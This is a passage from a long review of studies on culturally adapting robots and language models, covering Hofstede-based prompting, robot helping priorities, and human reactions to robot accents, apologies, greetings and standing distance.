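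Whether a model's answers count as correct can depend on the edition of Hofstede's scores. Kharchenko and colleagues used a newer edition, in which the United States scores 60 for individualism, close to Japan. They therefore treat the models' mostly collectivist answers for Japan and individualist ones for the United States as a likely error. Those answers are correct by the older scores, 46 for Japan and 91 for the United States, which fit Luther and Brown's distances.

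Developers can also train a model on examples instead of relying on a prompt. Liu and her co-authors put their verbal descriptions of Hofstede's scores, along with similar descriptions from another map of world values, into the prompts of a large Llama model. The model generated everyday conversations set in Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. In one Chinese scene, a security guard gives an older tourist directions to the toilet and offers to walk him there. The model's output attributed the offer to the respect expected towards older people in Chinese culture. Another model filtered out poor conversations, and the researchers trained seven smaller models on the rest.

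They tested these models on 44 questions from the World Values Survey, using the profiles of real respondents. A Llama model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improved the most. It matched the real respondent's answer 32 per cent of the time before training and 40 per cent afterwards. Training on conversations about mathematics, or on factual conversations about the five cultures, made little difference, so the social conversations seem to have mattered. But none of the comparisons removed Hofstede's dimensions from the prompts, so the dimensions may not have contributed to the improvement.

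The same study also tested prompts on models without extra training. For six of the seven models, a profile with the person's country, age, education and job matched the spread of real answers slightly better than a prompt that gave only the culture. Personal details seem to help even when the aim is to reproduce a country's answers.

In all of these tests, the model chooses from a list, and the form of the question affects the result. *Break the Checkbox* (2025), which uses items from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, reports that models' answers vary significantly with how tightly the question restricts them. Less restricted prompts often brought the answers closer to the culture's values. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (2026) criticises rating scales because people mostly use language models for open-ended writing,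 where values emerge indirectly. A robot's conversation is also open-ended, so a model may do better or worse in speech than on a questionnaire.

### Whom should the robot help first?

Ng and Kasneci tested models in robot roles, but only in text. They wrote nine situations in which a robot must choose whom to help first. In one, a therapy robot chooses between helping three residents with dementia and helping a fourth, when all four risk severe distress. The other situations set young people against old, or people of higher status against those of lower status. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) made 57,600 decisions for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, in each country's main language.

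For comparison, the researchers used data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people worldwide decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. These data don't come from Hofstede's model. People in all four countries tended to favour the larger group, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. The preference for the larger group was much stronger in the United States than in Japan, where it was the weakest of the 117 countries compared.

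Ng and Kasneci asked whether the models put the countries in the right order. Four countries make six pairs. A pair is concordant if the model favours, say, the larger group more often in the country where people do so more strongly, and discordant if it does the opposite. The measure is

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs,

which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a completely reversed one. With four concordant pairs and two discordant ones, it is 0.33.

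Over all decisions τ was 0.09, so the models hardly followed the differences between countries. τ was 0.05 whether or not the model was told which country the robot was in and that it mainly served local people. Also asking the model to reason step by step lowered τ to −0.08, but adding examples of how people in the country tend to choose raised it to 0.32.

Those examples nearly gave the model the answer. One pattern stated that people in the country often put the many first, but sometimes the few. Ng and Kasneci argue that the models did not simply copy the hint, because its effect was uneven. The share of results that followed the countries' order rose from 31 to 81 per cent for choices about status, but fell from 46 to 25 per cent for choices between many and few. They also consider such long prompts impractical for a robot in conversation.

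The choice of model mattered at least as much. Mistral Large reached a τ of 0.32 overall, while the other three models stayed close to zero. In choices between many and few, GPT-4o's results usually did not differ between the countries. A hospital that changed its robot's language model could therefore change whom the robot helps first, even if it kept the same cultural prompt. Ng and Kasneci do not claim that a robot should follow national preferences, which may conflict with laws against discrimination. Preferences about fatal car crashes also may not apply to a queue for therapy.

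### Do people find the result fitting?

Researchers have to ask people who know a culture whether speech suits it. Liu and her co-authors did this on a small scale, showing five of their generated conversations per culture to people from that culture. These raters found all of the Chinese and Japanese conversations acceptable, and four of the five for each of the German, British and Mexican cultures. But two raters from the same culture could disagree sharply, one calling a conversation excellent and the other calling it impossible for that culture. The raters also checked the model's explanations of why the characters spoke as they did, and accepted 92 per cent of those based on Japanese culture but only 61 per cent of those based on German culture.

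*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark annotated by raters from different cultures. It treats the right style as depending on the situation and the relationship as well as the culture. The leading models of the time struggled to adapt. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the model isn't told the other character's culture. In 1,264 simulated scenarios from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, the model has to infer the norms from the conversation and achieves its goal only if it follows them. Another language model scores the results, so a high score would reflect that model's judgement rather than the judgement of people from these cultures.

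Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HiCAP*, add personality to culture. Their system treats culture as a category and does not use Hofstede's scores. Inside the model, gates with values between 0 and 1 control how strongly each layer changes the text it is processing. One gate, m, depends only on culture and sets a general tone. Another, r, depends on personality and is recalculated for each word or part of a word. The system mixes them:

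g = (1 − α)m + αr.

The weight on personality, α, increases from layer to layer, so culture dominates in the early layers and personality in the later ones. For example, if the culture gate m is 0.8 and the personality gate r is 0.4 (invented numbers), the combined gate is 0.7 in an early layer where α is 0.25, and 0.5 in a later one where α is 0.75. Two users from the same country can therefore get different replies if their personalities differ.

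When the system has no information about the user, it guesses culture and personality from the conversation. In a test on dialogue from Chinese television dramas, it classified speakers as high or low on each of five personality traits. It was right 71 per cent of the time on average, but only 57 per cent for openness, not far above chance. A robot that adapts to a wrong guess about personality may be no better than one that adapts only to nationality.

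Shen and colleagues tested HiCAP's replies on the Chinese dialogues and on 3,000 questions from six countries. On the six-country set, HiCAP scored 0.176 for overlap with the wording of a reference reply, against 0.171 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the strongest general model in the comparison. The gaps in scores for similarity of meaning were about as small, and GPT-4o did slightly better on two of the six measures. Three other language models rated HiCAP's replies as about 98 per cent fluent and coherent. Nobody from the six countries judged whether the replies suited their culture, so the scores don't show whether users would find them polite.

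The clearest evidence from human judges concerns touch. Ren and Belpaeme (2025), in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, asked three GPT models to describe how a robot and a human could express twelve emotions by touching each other's forearms. The prompt specified Chinese culture, Belgian culture or no culture. For anger, one Belgian version was a swift slap on the back of the hand, and a Chinese one was a quick, firm drag down the arm. Ninety participants read the descriptions, without being touched by a robot, and chose one of the twelve emotions or "none of these" for each.

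Half of the 36 Chinese participants and half of the 36 Belgian participants read the Chinese descriptions, and the rest read the Belgian ones. Testing the effect of matching requires this crossed design. Averaged over the twelve emotions, participants recognised the emotion in 23 per cent of matched touches and 11 per cent of mismatched ones, compared with about 8 per cent expected from guessing. They were also more likely to call a mismatched touch inappropriate.

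But the matched descriptions did no better than neutral ones. Another 18 participants, with no specified cultural background, read descriptions written for no particular culture and also recognised 23 per cent. Because these were different people, this comparison is less reliable than the one between matched and mismatched touches. Still, it suggests that prompting for the wrong culture reduced recognition, and that prompting for the right one improved it little over an ordinary prompt.

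Participants also found many of the touches too intimate or unnatural, especially when they imagined the robot touching them. Naming the right culture to the models did not ensure that participants found it appropriate for a robot to touch someone. Among Chinese participants who read the Chinese versions, 29 per cent of judgements called a robot's touch on a human inappropriate, compared with 12 per cent for a human's touch on a robot.

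### Are users better served?

Two studies of real conversations come closer to this question, both with text chatbots. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, tested Hofstede's dimensions directly. They analysed existing conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their subject was style-matching, the tendency of two speakers to use similar kinds of words. For each kind of word they calculated

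1 − |U − C| / (U + C + 0.0001),

where U is the percentage of such words in the user's message and C the percentage in the chatbot's. If 4 per cent of the user's words and 2 per cent of the chatbot's express obligation, the match is about 0.67. The small number in the formula only prevents division by zero.

Chang and Wang compared 112 kinds of words across the six dimensions and found one significant effect. When users came from countries with high power distance, they and their chatbots matched more closely in words of obligation, such as "must" and "need". One significant result among 672 combinations of word type and dimension is weak support for Hofstede's model. The match could also reflect the topic, since a user who asks about duties or rules will get an answer that uses "must" often from any chatbot.

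Chang and Wang also tested whether one side's earlier word use helped to predict the other's, to see who was adapting to whom. Chatbots followed users more often than users followed chatbots. They followed users from individualist countries in 72 per cent of the word types and users from collectivist countries in 64 per cent. A model may therefore pick up some of a user's style without a cultural prompt. Chang and Wang left the effects on users' trust and rapport to future research.

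*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot increases empathy between cultures. In the experiment, 605 people from the United States and Latin America discussed issues such as abortion and the death penalty with one of three versions of a chatbot. The culturally aligned version presented the range of opinions within a particular country, another discussed the issue without this alignment, and a third was stubborn and gave no cultural background. The culturally aligned version increased empathy among the Americans but not among the Latin Americans. The same kind of cultural prompt can therefore help one group of users and not another, although the experiment tested the chatbot's knowledge of a country rather than its manners, and did not test Hofstede's model.

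As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a user study of a physical robot that received Hofstede scores in its prompt. The evidence on how people respond to a robot in the room comes from earlier experiments with scripted speech.

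## Do people trust a robot more when it speaks in their culture's style?

How much people say they trust a robot doesn't always match how often they follow its advice, so it matters which of the two an experimenter measured. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025.

### Implicit and explicit advice

The earliest experiments tested Hall's distinction as implicit versus explicit communication. In 2009, Rau, Li and Li had a robot make recommendations to Chinese and German participants either implicitly or explicitly, in the participants' own language or in English. Chinese participants rated the robot as more likeable, trustworthy and credible when it spoke implicitly. German participants were less likely to accept the implicit robot's recommendations.

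In *Responsiveness to robots*, Wang, Rau and colleagues (2009) found that Chinese participants responded more to a robot with an implicit style. They also varied whether the robot belonged to the participant's own group or to another. But all the participants were Chinese, and people elsewhere might also have preferred the less blunt robot.

A year later, Wang and colleagues added American participants in *When in Rome*. The implicit style led Chinese participants to change their decisions more than Americans did, which fits a matching effect on behaviour. However, Chinese participants viewed the robot more negatively than Americans did and, as a result, relied less on its advice. An implicit style may therefore make a robot more persuasive to Chinese users than an explicit one, but still leave them less trusting than American users.

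More compliance can also benefit the robot's owner instead of the user. *A Machiavellian robot in the wild, exploiting the culture of passersby*, a thesis from the University of Manitoba, explores the idea that a robot in a public place could use people's culture to get more help from them.

The three advice experiments had no neutral robot, but Sanoubari and Young included one in *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*. They recruited Indian and American viewers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, showed them a short video of three humanoid robots interacting, and asked them how appropriate the robots were for a range of tasks. Indians and Americans preferred different styles for one task, the care of older adults. A single difference among several tasks could be chance, and watching robots talk to each other is quite different from deciding whether to take their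 advice.

### Expertise and politeness

A robot can also gain credibility by sounding like an expert. It can offer more facts or use rhetorical cues, such as mentioning its experience. For example, a robot guide might say that it sends many visitors to a museum, instead of that many visitors go there.

Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues tested both methods on 48 Americans in English and 48 Lebanese participants in Arabic in *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (2015). Lim and colleagues list the robots as small humanoids built from Lego Mindstorms, a robotics kit. Participants chose between two robots' travel suggestions, so the experiment measured which robot's advice they followed, not just which robot they liked. In both languages, participants were less likely to follow a robot with little knowledge and little rhetoric. Rhetoric had more influence in Arabic than in English.

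A second experiment, with 32 participants, compared Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, with the local dialect. When the robot's speech showed both knowledge and rhetorical skill, people followed its advice more often if it spoke the dialect. When its speech showed neither, the dialect did not help. This suggests that similarity alone does not create trust, and that listeners wanted evidence of expertise before a shared dialect made them trust the robot more.

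Research on politeness gives designers another reason to be careful with implicit speech. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found in *What a Thing to Say!* that people expect a robot to vary its politeness but do not expect it to copy human politeness exactly. Participants judged direct, formal wording more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal wording. A later replication with 200 online participants supported this result, and some of them found indirect phrasing uncanny or irritating. These studies did not compare cultures, and indirect wording might do better if it were also formal. Still, users who value indirectness in other people may find it odd in a robot.

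### Bad news, praise and criticism

In *Experimental Contrastive Pragmatics Using Robots*, Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020) describe how Danish staff at an IT desk in the Danish-German border region would say "we can't help you", where a German would expect "I'm sorry, but ...". This led them to ask Danish and German speakers how they would tell someone about a delayed train, a missed bus or a chocolate bar that was out of stock. Danes more often just stated the facts, although many of them also apologised.

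The researchers then asked people which type of chocolate they would choose for a year's supply. In a video, a small humanoid robot announced that their choice was unavailable. One version of the robot gave only the facts, and the other added phrases such as "I'm really sorry". The 372 participants included 40 native speakers of Danish, 55 of English and 196 of German.

All the groups rated the apologetic robot as friendlier than the plain one, and the apology made more difference to the Danes' ratings of friendliness and politeness than to the other groups'. This doesn't fit the idea that people like robots that talk as they do, which predicts that the Danes would mind the plain robot less than the Germans did. People may be blunt themselves and still like to hear an apology. The test results imply that the apology accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in friendliness ratings.

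In their second experiment, Fischer and Depka Prondzinska compared styles of feedback. They first collected reactions to two business ideas from a few people in Denmark, Germany and Poland. Poles strengthened their praise ("You have done great"), while Germans often toned it down ("The task was done pretty well"). Danes and Poles softened their criticism, and Germans sometimes sharpened theirs. The robot then used these styles, always in English, to give 236 Danes, Germans and Poles feedback on how they had done in two short tasks.

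Poles found Polish-style praise more motivating and empathetic than the other groups did, as one would expect if matching the user's culture helps. But Danes found Danish-style praise less motivating than Germans did, and Poles found German-style praise more motivating, friendly and polite than Germans did. All groups, including Germans, responded badly to German-style criticism.

All three countries count as individualist on Hofstede's scores, and one theory of feedback implies that people in individualist countries should respond to criticism similarly. A popular business book that applies Hall's distinction also classes all three as direct cultures. The groups did give similar ratings to Polish-style criticism and mostly to Danish-style criticism. They disagreed more about praise, and Danes rated German-style criticism especially low. These results don't refute Hofstede's model, because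 the three countries differ considerably on his other five dimensions and the researchers didn't predict how those differences would affect feedback.

### Accents and dialects

Changing a robot's accent is a convenient way to give it a background, because it is easy to do and listeners readily notice it. In *Trust and Accent* (2026), participants listened to two identical-looking NAO robots, which are small humanoids. Both introduced themselves in the participant's own language, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. Participants then chose which robot should fetch a white ball. Of the 60 Italians, 75 per cent chose the robot with the native accent, and so did 81 per cent of the 37 Arabic speakers.

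Participants made a choice rather than just giving a rating, but not much depended on it. They had to pick one of the two robots, so even a slight preference could decide it. Some said that the native accent was clearer or that they understood it better. If that was the main reason, they chose that robot because it was easier to follow, and they need not have felt any kinship with it.

Age made a large difference. In the study's statistical model, participants aged 16 to 30 had a probability of about 0.9 of choosing the native accent, compared with 0.3 or less for those over 45. The participants' average age was 28, so the estimate for older people is probably unreliable. If it held up, it would complicate the design of care robots, which often serve older people.

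When a robot speaks a foreign language with the listener's own accent, the match can backfire. Obremski, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of mixed-cultural speech on the stereotypical perception of a virtual robot*, recruited 218 native speakers of English or German. Each watched a video of an animated robot advertising network software in English, with either a standard American voice or a synthetic German accent. The researchers expected German listeners to find the German-accented robot warmer, more competent and more likeable. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

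| | English speakers, standard voice | English speakers, German accent | German speakers, standard voice | German speakers, German accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 2.54 |
| Credibility | 3.23 | 3.48 | 3.17 | 2.63 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.71 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 2.73 |

The formula for the matching effect, given earlier, applies directly. For competence it gives

½ [(3.61 − 3.60) + (2.54 − 3.22)] ≈ −0.34,

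and for credibility about −0.40. Matching the robot's accent to the listener lowered both ratings, and both effects were statistically significant, though small. They accounted for 4 to 5 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

Both groups found the German accent harder to understand, but by almost the same amount, so this alone does not explain why only the Germans rated the robot lower. Obremski and colleagues suggest that listeners may have heard the accent as a technical fault or as a sign of weak English. Germans might be quicker to notice such faults in an imitation of their own accent. English speakers rated the German accent slightly more credible, which fits the researchers' other prediction, that it would evoke a stereotype of Germans as trustworthy. English speakers gave both voices the same score for conscientiousness, which the researchers used to test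 the stereotype of Germans as hard-working.

The robot Pepper seemed warmer to people when it spoke their regional language, but there is no sign that they trusted it more. In *Talking like one of us* (Sievers and Russwinkel, 2024), 17 people in northern Germany talked to Pepper twice, once in standard High German and once in Low German, a regional language. The content was identical, and about half of the participants heard Low German first. They rated the robot's warmth at 3.72 out of 5 on average in Low German and 3.44 in High German, a significant difference (p = 0.027). Ratings of competence stayed at 3.7, and scores for "reliable" fell slightly, from 3.59 to 3.41.

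Only seven of the participants knew Low German well. Some of the others remembered it as their grandparents' language, and the researchers suspect that this made it sound cosy. They did not test anyone from outside the region, so they could not check whether Low German also appeals to people with no connection to it.

Obremski and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment, led by Birgit Lugrin in 2020, that paid closer attention to listeners' own speech. Participants judged a robot more competent when it spoke standard German than when it spoke a regional dialect. But the more of the dialect they spoke, the higher they rated the dialect-speaking robot's competence, likeability and social skills. A national setting for "German" would not account for this difference between listeners from the same country.

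### A robot's apparent nationality

A robot can seem foreign without speaking differently. In a 2012 experiment by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt, German participants were told that a robot came from either a German or a Turkish university, and it had a matching name. They rated the "German" robot as warmer and felt closer to it. *Trust and Accent* reports that another team later tried to replicate this preference and found no significant difference. That team had wondered whether people were responding to the robot as a compatriot or judging it as they would a car, by the reputation of the country that made it.

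In *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI*, Cumbal, Axelsson and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's first impressions of a robot's nationality persist after a conversation with it. They first asked 80 residents of Sweden to rate short recordings of accented English and pictures of robot faces. They combined voices and faces into four characters intended to seem British, Chinese, Kenyan and Swedish. In the ratings, the British and Kenyan combinations scored higher for competence than the Chinese and Swedish ones.

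Another 74 residents of Sweden then each met one of the four characters in person. Furhat, a robot head with an animated human-like face, played the characters and presented the work of the painter Dorothea Tanning for six to seven minutes. GPT-3, an early large language model, worded the facts and answered questions. After the presentation, participants' ratings of competence and likeability did not differ significantly between the four characters. Another 32 people met the Kenyan or Swedish character over a video call and rated both 3.10 for competence on average.

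Participants complained about slow or limited responses and poor speech quality, and the robot mispronounced names and years. A few minutes of frustrating interaction may affect people's judgment of a robot more than its accent does. Cumbal and colleagues conclude that national stereotypes have only a weak effect, at least on young, educated people in an international setting.

The test was weak for two of the four characters, though. Only 29 per cent of those who met the "British" robot identified it as British, and 21 per cent of those who met the "Chinese" robot identified it as Chinese. A robot can hardly evoke a stereotype of a nationality that people don't recognise. The researchers also recruited only 28 people for these two characters combined, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The Swedish robot was a better test, since 81 per cent identified it correctly.

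Swedes rated the Swedish robot less competent than international participants did, at 2.87 compared with 3.34. They rated the Chinese robot significantly higher, at 3.75, although very few of them met it. The Swedish accent came from running English text through Swedish speech software, which exaggerates the accent, so it may have sounded like a caricature to Swedes but not to the others. Swedes remembered more of what the Swedish robot said than international participants did, but the difference was not significant, and it reversed in the video calls.

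Cumbal and colleagues read an older result the same way. In 2014, Haring and colleagues showed Australian and Japanese participants an android that looked like a Japanese woman. After meeting it, the Australians found it more humanlike, likeable and intelligent than the Japanese did, and they trusted it more after playing an economic game with it. Perhaps the android was less convincing to people who knew many Japanese women. But the study had no Australian-looking android for comparison, and Haring's team thought that Japanese participants were more sceptical because they were more used to robots.

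In 2013, Makatchev and colleagues gave Hala, a robot with a face on a screen, the looks and manners of either a native speaker of American English or an Arabic speaker using English as a second language. Seventeen American and thirteen Arabic participants judged it. The robot's behaviour signalled its background more clearly than its face did, especially for the American version, but the study found no evidence that participants favoured the robot that resembled them.

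### Similarity or familiar norms?

The experiments started from different ideas of culture, and their results support different explanations. None of them used Hofstede's scores to decide how the robot should speak.

| Study | Source of the prediction | Explanation that fits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *When in Rome* | Hall's distinction | Norm-following or similarity |
| Sanoubari and Young | Hall's distinction | Either, but for one task only |
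| Andrist and colleagues | Language and nationality | Norm-following for rhetoric; neither for dialect |
| Fischer and Depka Prondzinska, bad news | Observed national habits | Neither |
| Fischer and Depka Prondzinska, feedback | Hofstede's individualism and Hall's distinction, which both predicted similar reactions | Either for Polish praise; neither for Danish or German praise |
| *Trust and Accent* | Nationality and native language | Either, or easier listening |
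| Obremski and colleagues | Nationality and national stereotypes | Norm-following, for German listeners |
| Sievers and Russwinkel | Regional identity | Similarity, for warmth only |
| Cumbal and colleagues | Nationality | Neither |

Testing accents in a second language can separate the two explanations, which the experiments marked "either" could not do. A robot that speaks English with a German accent is more like a German listener, but its English differs from what Germans learn at school. The Germans in Obremski and colleagues' experiment preferred the standard voice.

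Other listeners have also favoured accents that weren't their own. Cumbal and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Singaporeans found a virtual help-desk assistant more polite with a British accent than with a Singaporean one. In a 2020 survey of about 500 British people, most wanted a robot to have a standard southern accent, and their own regional accent was among the least popular. But the survey asked people to imagine a robot's voice, and many may never have heard a robot with their own accent.

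A 2007 study by Dahlbäck and colleagues is a strong counterexample. In it, 96 Swedish and American participants listened to tourist information from a computer voice with a Swedish or an American accent. Both groups preferred their own accent, even when the information was about the other country, which a local voice might be expected to know better. Cumbal and colleagues point out that this study used a different task from the experiments that found the opposite, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

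Part of the disagreement may come from treating warmth and competence as one thing. In a 2012 experiment that Obremski and colleagues describe, listeners found an unseen tour guide more natural and relaxed in Viennese dialect, but more competent and intelligent in standard Austrian German. A dialect might therefore suit a companion robot better than one that explains prescriptions. However, Pepper seemed warmer in Low German and no less competent, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

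## Do matched greetings, gestures and distances make people more comfortable?

A robot can follow a culture's norms with its body as well as its speech, for instance by bowing instead of waving or stopping farther away. Researchers have often changed several of these behaviours and the language at once, so it is hard to tell which change people respond to. Nearly all the experiments below date from before 2020.

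### A bow or a hand on the heart

In *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013) had 61 people in Egypt and Japan meet two robots by video call. The robots were the same humanoid in different colours. As KOBIAN, it bowed and said "Konnichi wa", introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent, and bowed again with a phrase that Japanese colleagues use at the end of a working day. As AL-BIAN, it raised a hand and said "Alsalamo alikum", introduced itself in English with an Arabic accent, and left with a hand on its heart and a nod. A Japanese student introduced KOBIAN and an Arabic-speaking student introduced AL-BIAN. None of the participants noticed that the calls were recordings.

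The experiment tested national customs, not Hofstede's model. It had the crossed design needed to test matching, and the researchers separated people who knew the other culture from those who did not. The table shows each group's rating of the robot from its own culture minus its rating of the other robot, both on scales from 1 to 5. A negative number means the group rated the other robot higher.

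| | Japanese (18) | Japanese familiar with the Middle East (12) | Egyptians familiar with Japan (13) | Egyptians (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural closeness | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Wish to meet it again | 0.39 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Greeting gesture | 0.56 | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Greeting words | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Spoken English | 0.11 | −0.42 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| Feeling of safety | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

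People who did not know the other culture favoured the robot matched to their own on every measure. The differences in cultural closeness (how polite, familiar, comprehensible and native the robot seemed) were statistically significant for both of these groups. Averaged across the two groups, the matching effect was 0.64 for the greeting words and 0.37 for the gesture. Among the Egyptians, the gesture made little difference compared with the robot's English.

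But the gesture never appeared without the matching language and accent, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. Asking about the gesture separately does not solve the problem, because someone who enjoys being greeted in Arabic may also like the accompanying wave more. When participants explained their choice of robot, 42 per cent of the reasons concerned language or how easy the robot was to understand. Trovato and colleagues take the remaining reasons as a sign that language was not the only factor, but many of those concerned a sense of familiarity, which hearing one's own language could easily produce.

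They proposed a follow-up in which neither robot speaks the participants' mother tongue, and one robot's gestures come from a culturally close country and the other's from a distant one. Bruno and colleagues cite a similar experiment as preliminary evidence, with Dutch participants and robots customised for German and Japanese culture. If those robots spoke German and Japanese, the design would reduce the language problem but not remove it, because Dutch speakers can follow German far more easily than Japanese.

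The evidence on comfort itself is mixed. Participants rated how relaxed and calm they felt before the calls and after each one. Those unfamiliar with the other culture felt slightly safer after meeting the robot matched to their own culture and slightly less safe after meeting the other robot, but neither change was statistically significant.

Participants' facial expressions and head movements showed a clearer difference. An examiner counted negative signs such as frowns and head shakes. Egyptians who did not know Japan averaged 0.83 negative signs with the Japanese robot and 0.06 with the Arabic one. Japanese participants who did not know the Middle East averaged 0.78 with the Arabic robot and 0.33 with the Japanese one. The examiner also ran the video and so knew which robot each person was watching, which may have influenced the count.

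Some participants may have frowned because a greeting in an unknown language puzzled them, rather than because they were uncomfortable. However, the students who introduced the robots used the same words and gestures, and participants hardly ever frowned at them. Each of the two groups showed only 0.11 negative signs per person with the foreign student. An unfamiliar greeting therefore seems to have bothered people mainly when a robot gave it. The robots also spoke for longer in accented English, and participants complained about both robots' voices, so some frowns may have been reactions to the sound.

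People were also more likely to return a greeting from the robot of their own culture. Among those unfamiliar with the other culture, the Japanese answered the Japanese robot in 21 per cent of cases and the Arabic robot in 4 per cent. The Egyptians answered the Arabic robot in 26 per cent and the Japanese robot in 13 per cent. Both groups answered the student from their own culture much more often, in 75 and 61 per cent of cases. Some who had not answered the robots said they did not think a robot would listen. A robot that showed it was listening might get more replies than one that only changed its bow to a wave.

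Trovato and colleagues also suspected that people judge a robot's imitation of their own culture's greeting more strictly than its imitation of a foreign one. A Japanese person might notice an incorrect bow angle that an Egyptian would miss. The ratings were inconclusive on this point. If they are right, a clumsy matched gesture could do worse than a simple wave, much as the imitation German accent did with German listeners.

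In the doctoral thesis *Development of culturally-adaptive non-verbal communication capabilities for humanoid robots*, Trovato (2014) gives the discomfort in this experiment as the reason for building the greeting system that later learned from Germans. The discomfort is a good reason to avoid foreign greetings, but a weaker reason to build a system that finds each person's own greeting, because the experiment had no neutral robot that just said "Hello".

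### How close should a robot stand?

Hall's and Hofstede's ideas lead to the same prediction about distance. In *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) expected Arabs to keep a smaller distance than Germans for two reasons. Germany scores higher on individualism, and the synthetic cultures based on Hofstede's dimensions describe individualists as standing apart and collectivists as physically close. Hall counted Arabs among the high-contact cultures and Germans in a medium-contact group. The fuzzy-logic framework's developers later checked their calculated distances against this experiment.

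Twelve Arab and twelve German participants each had two tasks with NAO robots, which are 56 centimetres tall. The robots were switched on but did not move or speak. In one task, participants imagined two robots in a friendly conversation and placed one of them at a comfortable distance from the other. In the other task, they imagined joining such a conversation, and placed both the robot and themselves. The order of the tasks varied at random. These are the average distances in centimetres:

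| | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking alone | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Between the two robots when a person joins them | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Between the person and the robots | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Germans stood about 20 centimetres farther from the robots than Arabs did, a significant difference. This gap was smaller than the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the Germans' distances, which was 26 centimetres. The two groups were equally tall on average, so height does not explain the result.

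Eresha and colleagues had also expected Germans to leave more space between the robots, but both groups left about the same. They suggest that participants did not see the robots as members of their own culture. If so, people care about their own space around a robot but do not assume that it shares their manners, which fits the norm-following explanation better than the similarity explanation.

The distances people keep from each other are also a poor guide to how far they will stand from a robot. Eresha and colleagues cite conversational distances of about 51 centimetres for European Americans and 23 to 25 centimetres for two Arabs. With a small robot, even the Arab participants stood more than twice the Arab figure away.

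These findings show what people choose when they arrange the scene themselves. Eresha and colleagues tested whether people like a matched distance by having two robots walk up to participants, most of whom had taken part before. The robots said "hello" and continued in gibberish, so that the content of their speech would not affect the result. Every participant saw one version in which the robots stopped at the Arab distance of 65 centimetres and another in which they stopped at the German distance of 85 centimetres.

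Half of the Arabs and half of the Germans preferred the Arab distance, so matching the distance to participants' culture had no effect on their preference. About half of the participants had not noticed the difference in distance. Some were too distracted by the gibberish and by robots that looked away at the wrong moment, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them.

Among the people who did notice, five of six Arabs preferred the Arab distance. Four of seven Germans preferred the German one, two preferred the Arab one, and one liked neither. Nine of the twelve people with a preference therefore chose the distance that matched their culture. If all twelve had chosen at random, nine or more would have matched about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers singled out this group only after the full results had disappointed them, so the tendency is a reason to run another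 experiment, not evidence that matching works.

Attitudes to robots were a better predictor of preferred distance than culture was. Before the robots approached, participants filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Those who later preferred the shorter distance had scored 2.75 on average, and those who preferred the longer one had scored 3.68. This difference was significant and did not depend on culture. Arabs and Germans had almost the same average score. Asking people how they feel about robots might therefore help a robot choose a better distance than asking where they come from.

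The experiment with Arabs and Germans supports a difference in the distances the two groups chose, but the full results show no preference for a robot matched to their own culture. The literature has sometimes overstated this evidence. For example, *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* lists interpersonal distance among the behaviours for which people tend to prefer a robot that follows their own culture's norms.

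Joosse and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of a virtual robot approaching a group to start a conversation, and asked how appropriate its approach was. According to Lim and colleagues, 86 Americans, 66 Argentinians and 29 Chinese people took part. Their answers broadly followed the norms for distance between people, except that the Argentinians answered much like the Americans. Argentina is a contact culture in Hall's grouping, meaning that people stand close together, and its individualism score from Hofstede is closer to China's than to that of the United States, so neither measure would have led a designer to the right setting for Argentinians.

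The groups also differed in average age (43 for the Americans, 33 for the Argentinians and 30 for the Chinese), so some of the apparent national differences could be generational. The participants only watched a video and were not approached by a real robot.

### Japanese students and an individualist robot

Most researchers who test matching assume that similarity is appealing. *Do I act familiar?* (Lugrin, Bartl and colleagues, 2018) examines this assumption, known as the similarity-attraction principle. The researchers gave a robot two conversational styles, one modelled on individualist cultures and one on collectivist cultures, and compared how German and Japanese people reacted. Their experiment comes closer to testing Hofstede's model than the greeting experiment does.

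Neither robot did significantly better, although if similarity attracts, the Germans should have preferred the individualist one and the Japanese the collectivist one. The Germans liked the individualist robot slightly more on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The Japanese showed no discomfort with the individualist robot.

The usual explanation is that the Japanese participants, who were students at a spring school in Germany, were used to German manners. A student who has spent weeks among Germans may no longer find direct talk rude, or even notice it. If that is right, the robot's individualist style was familiar to both groups.

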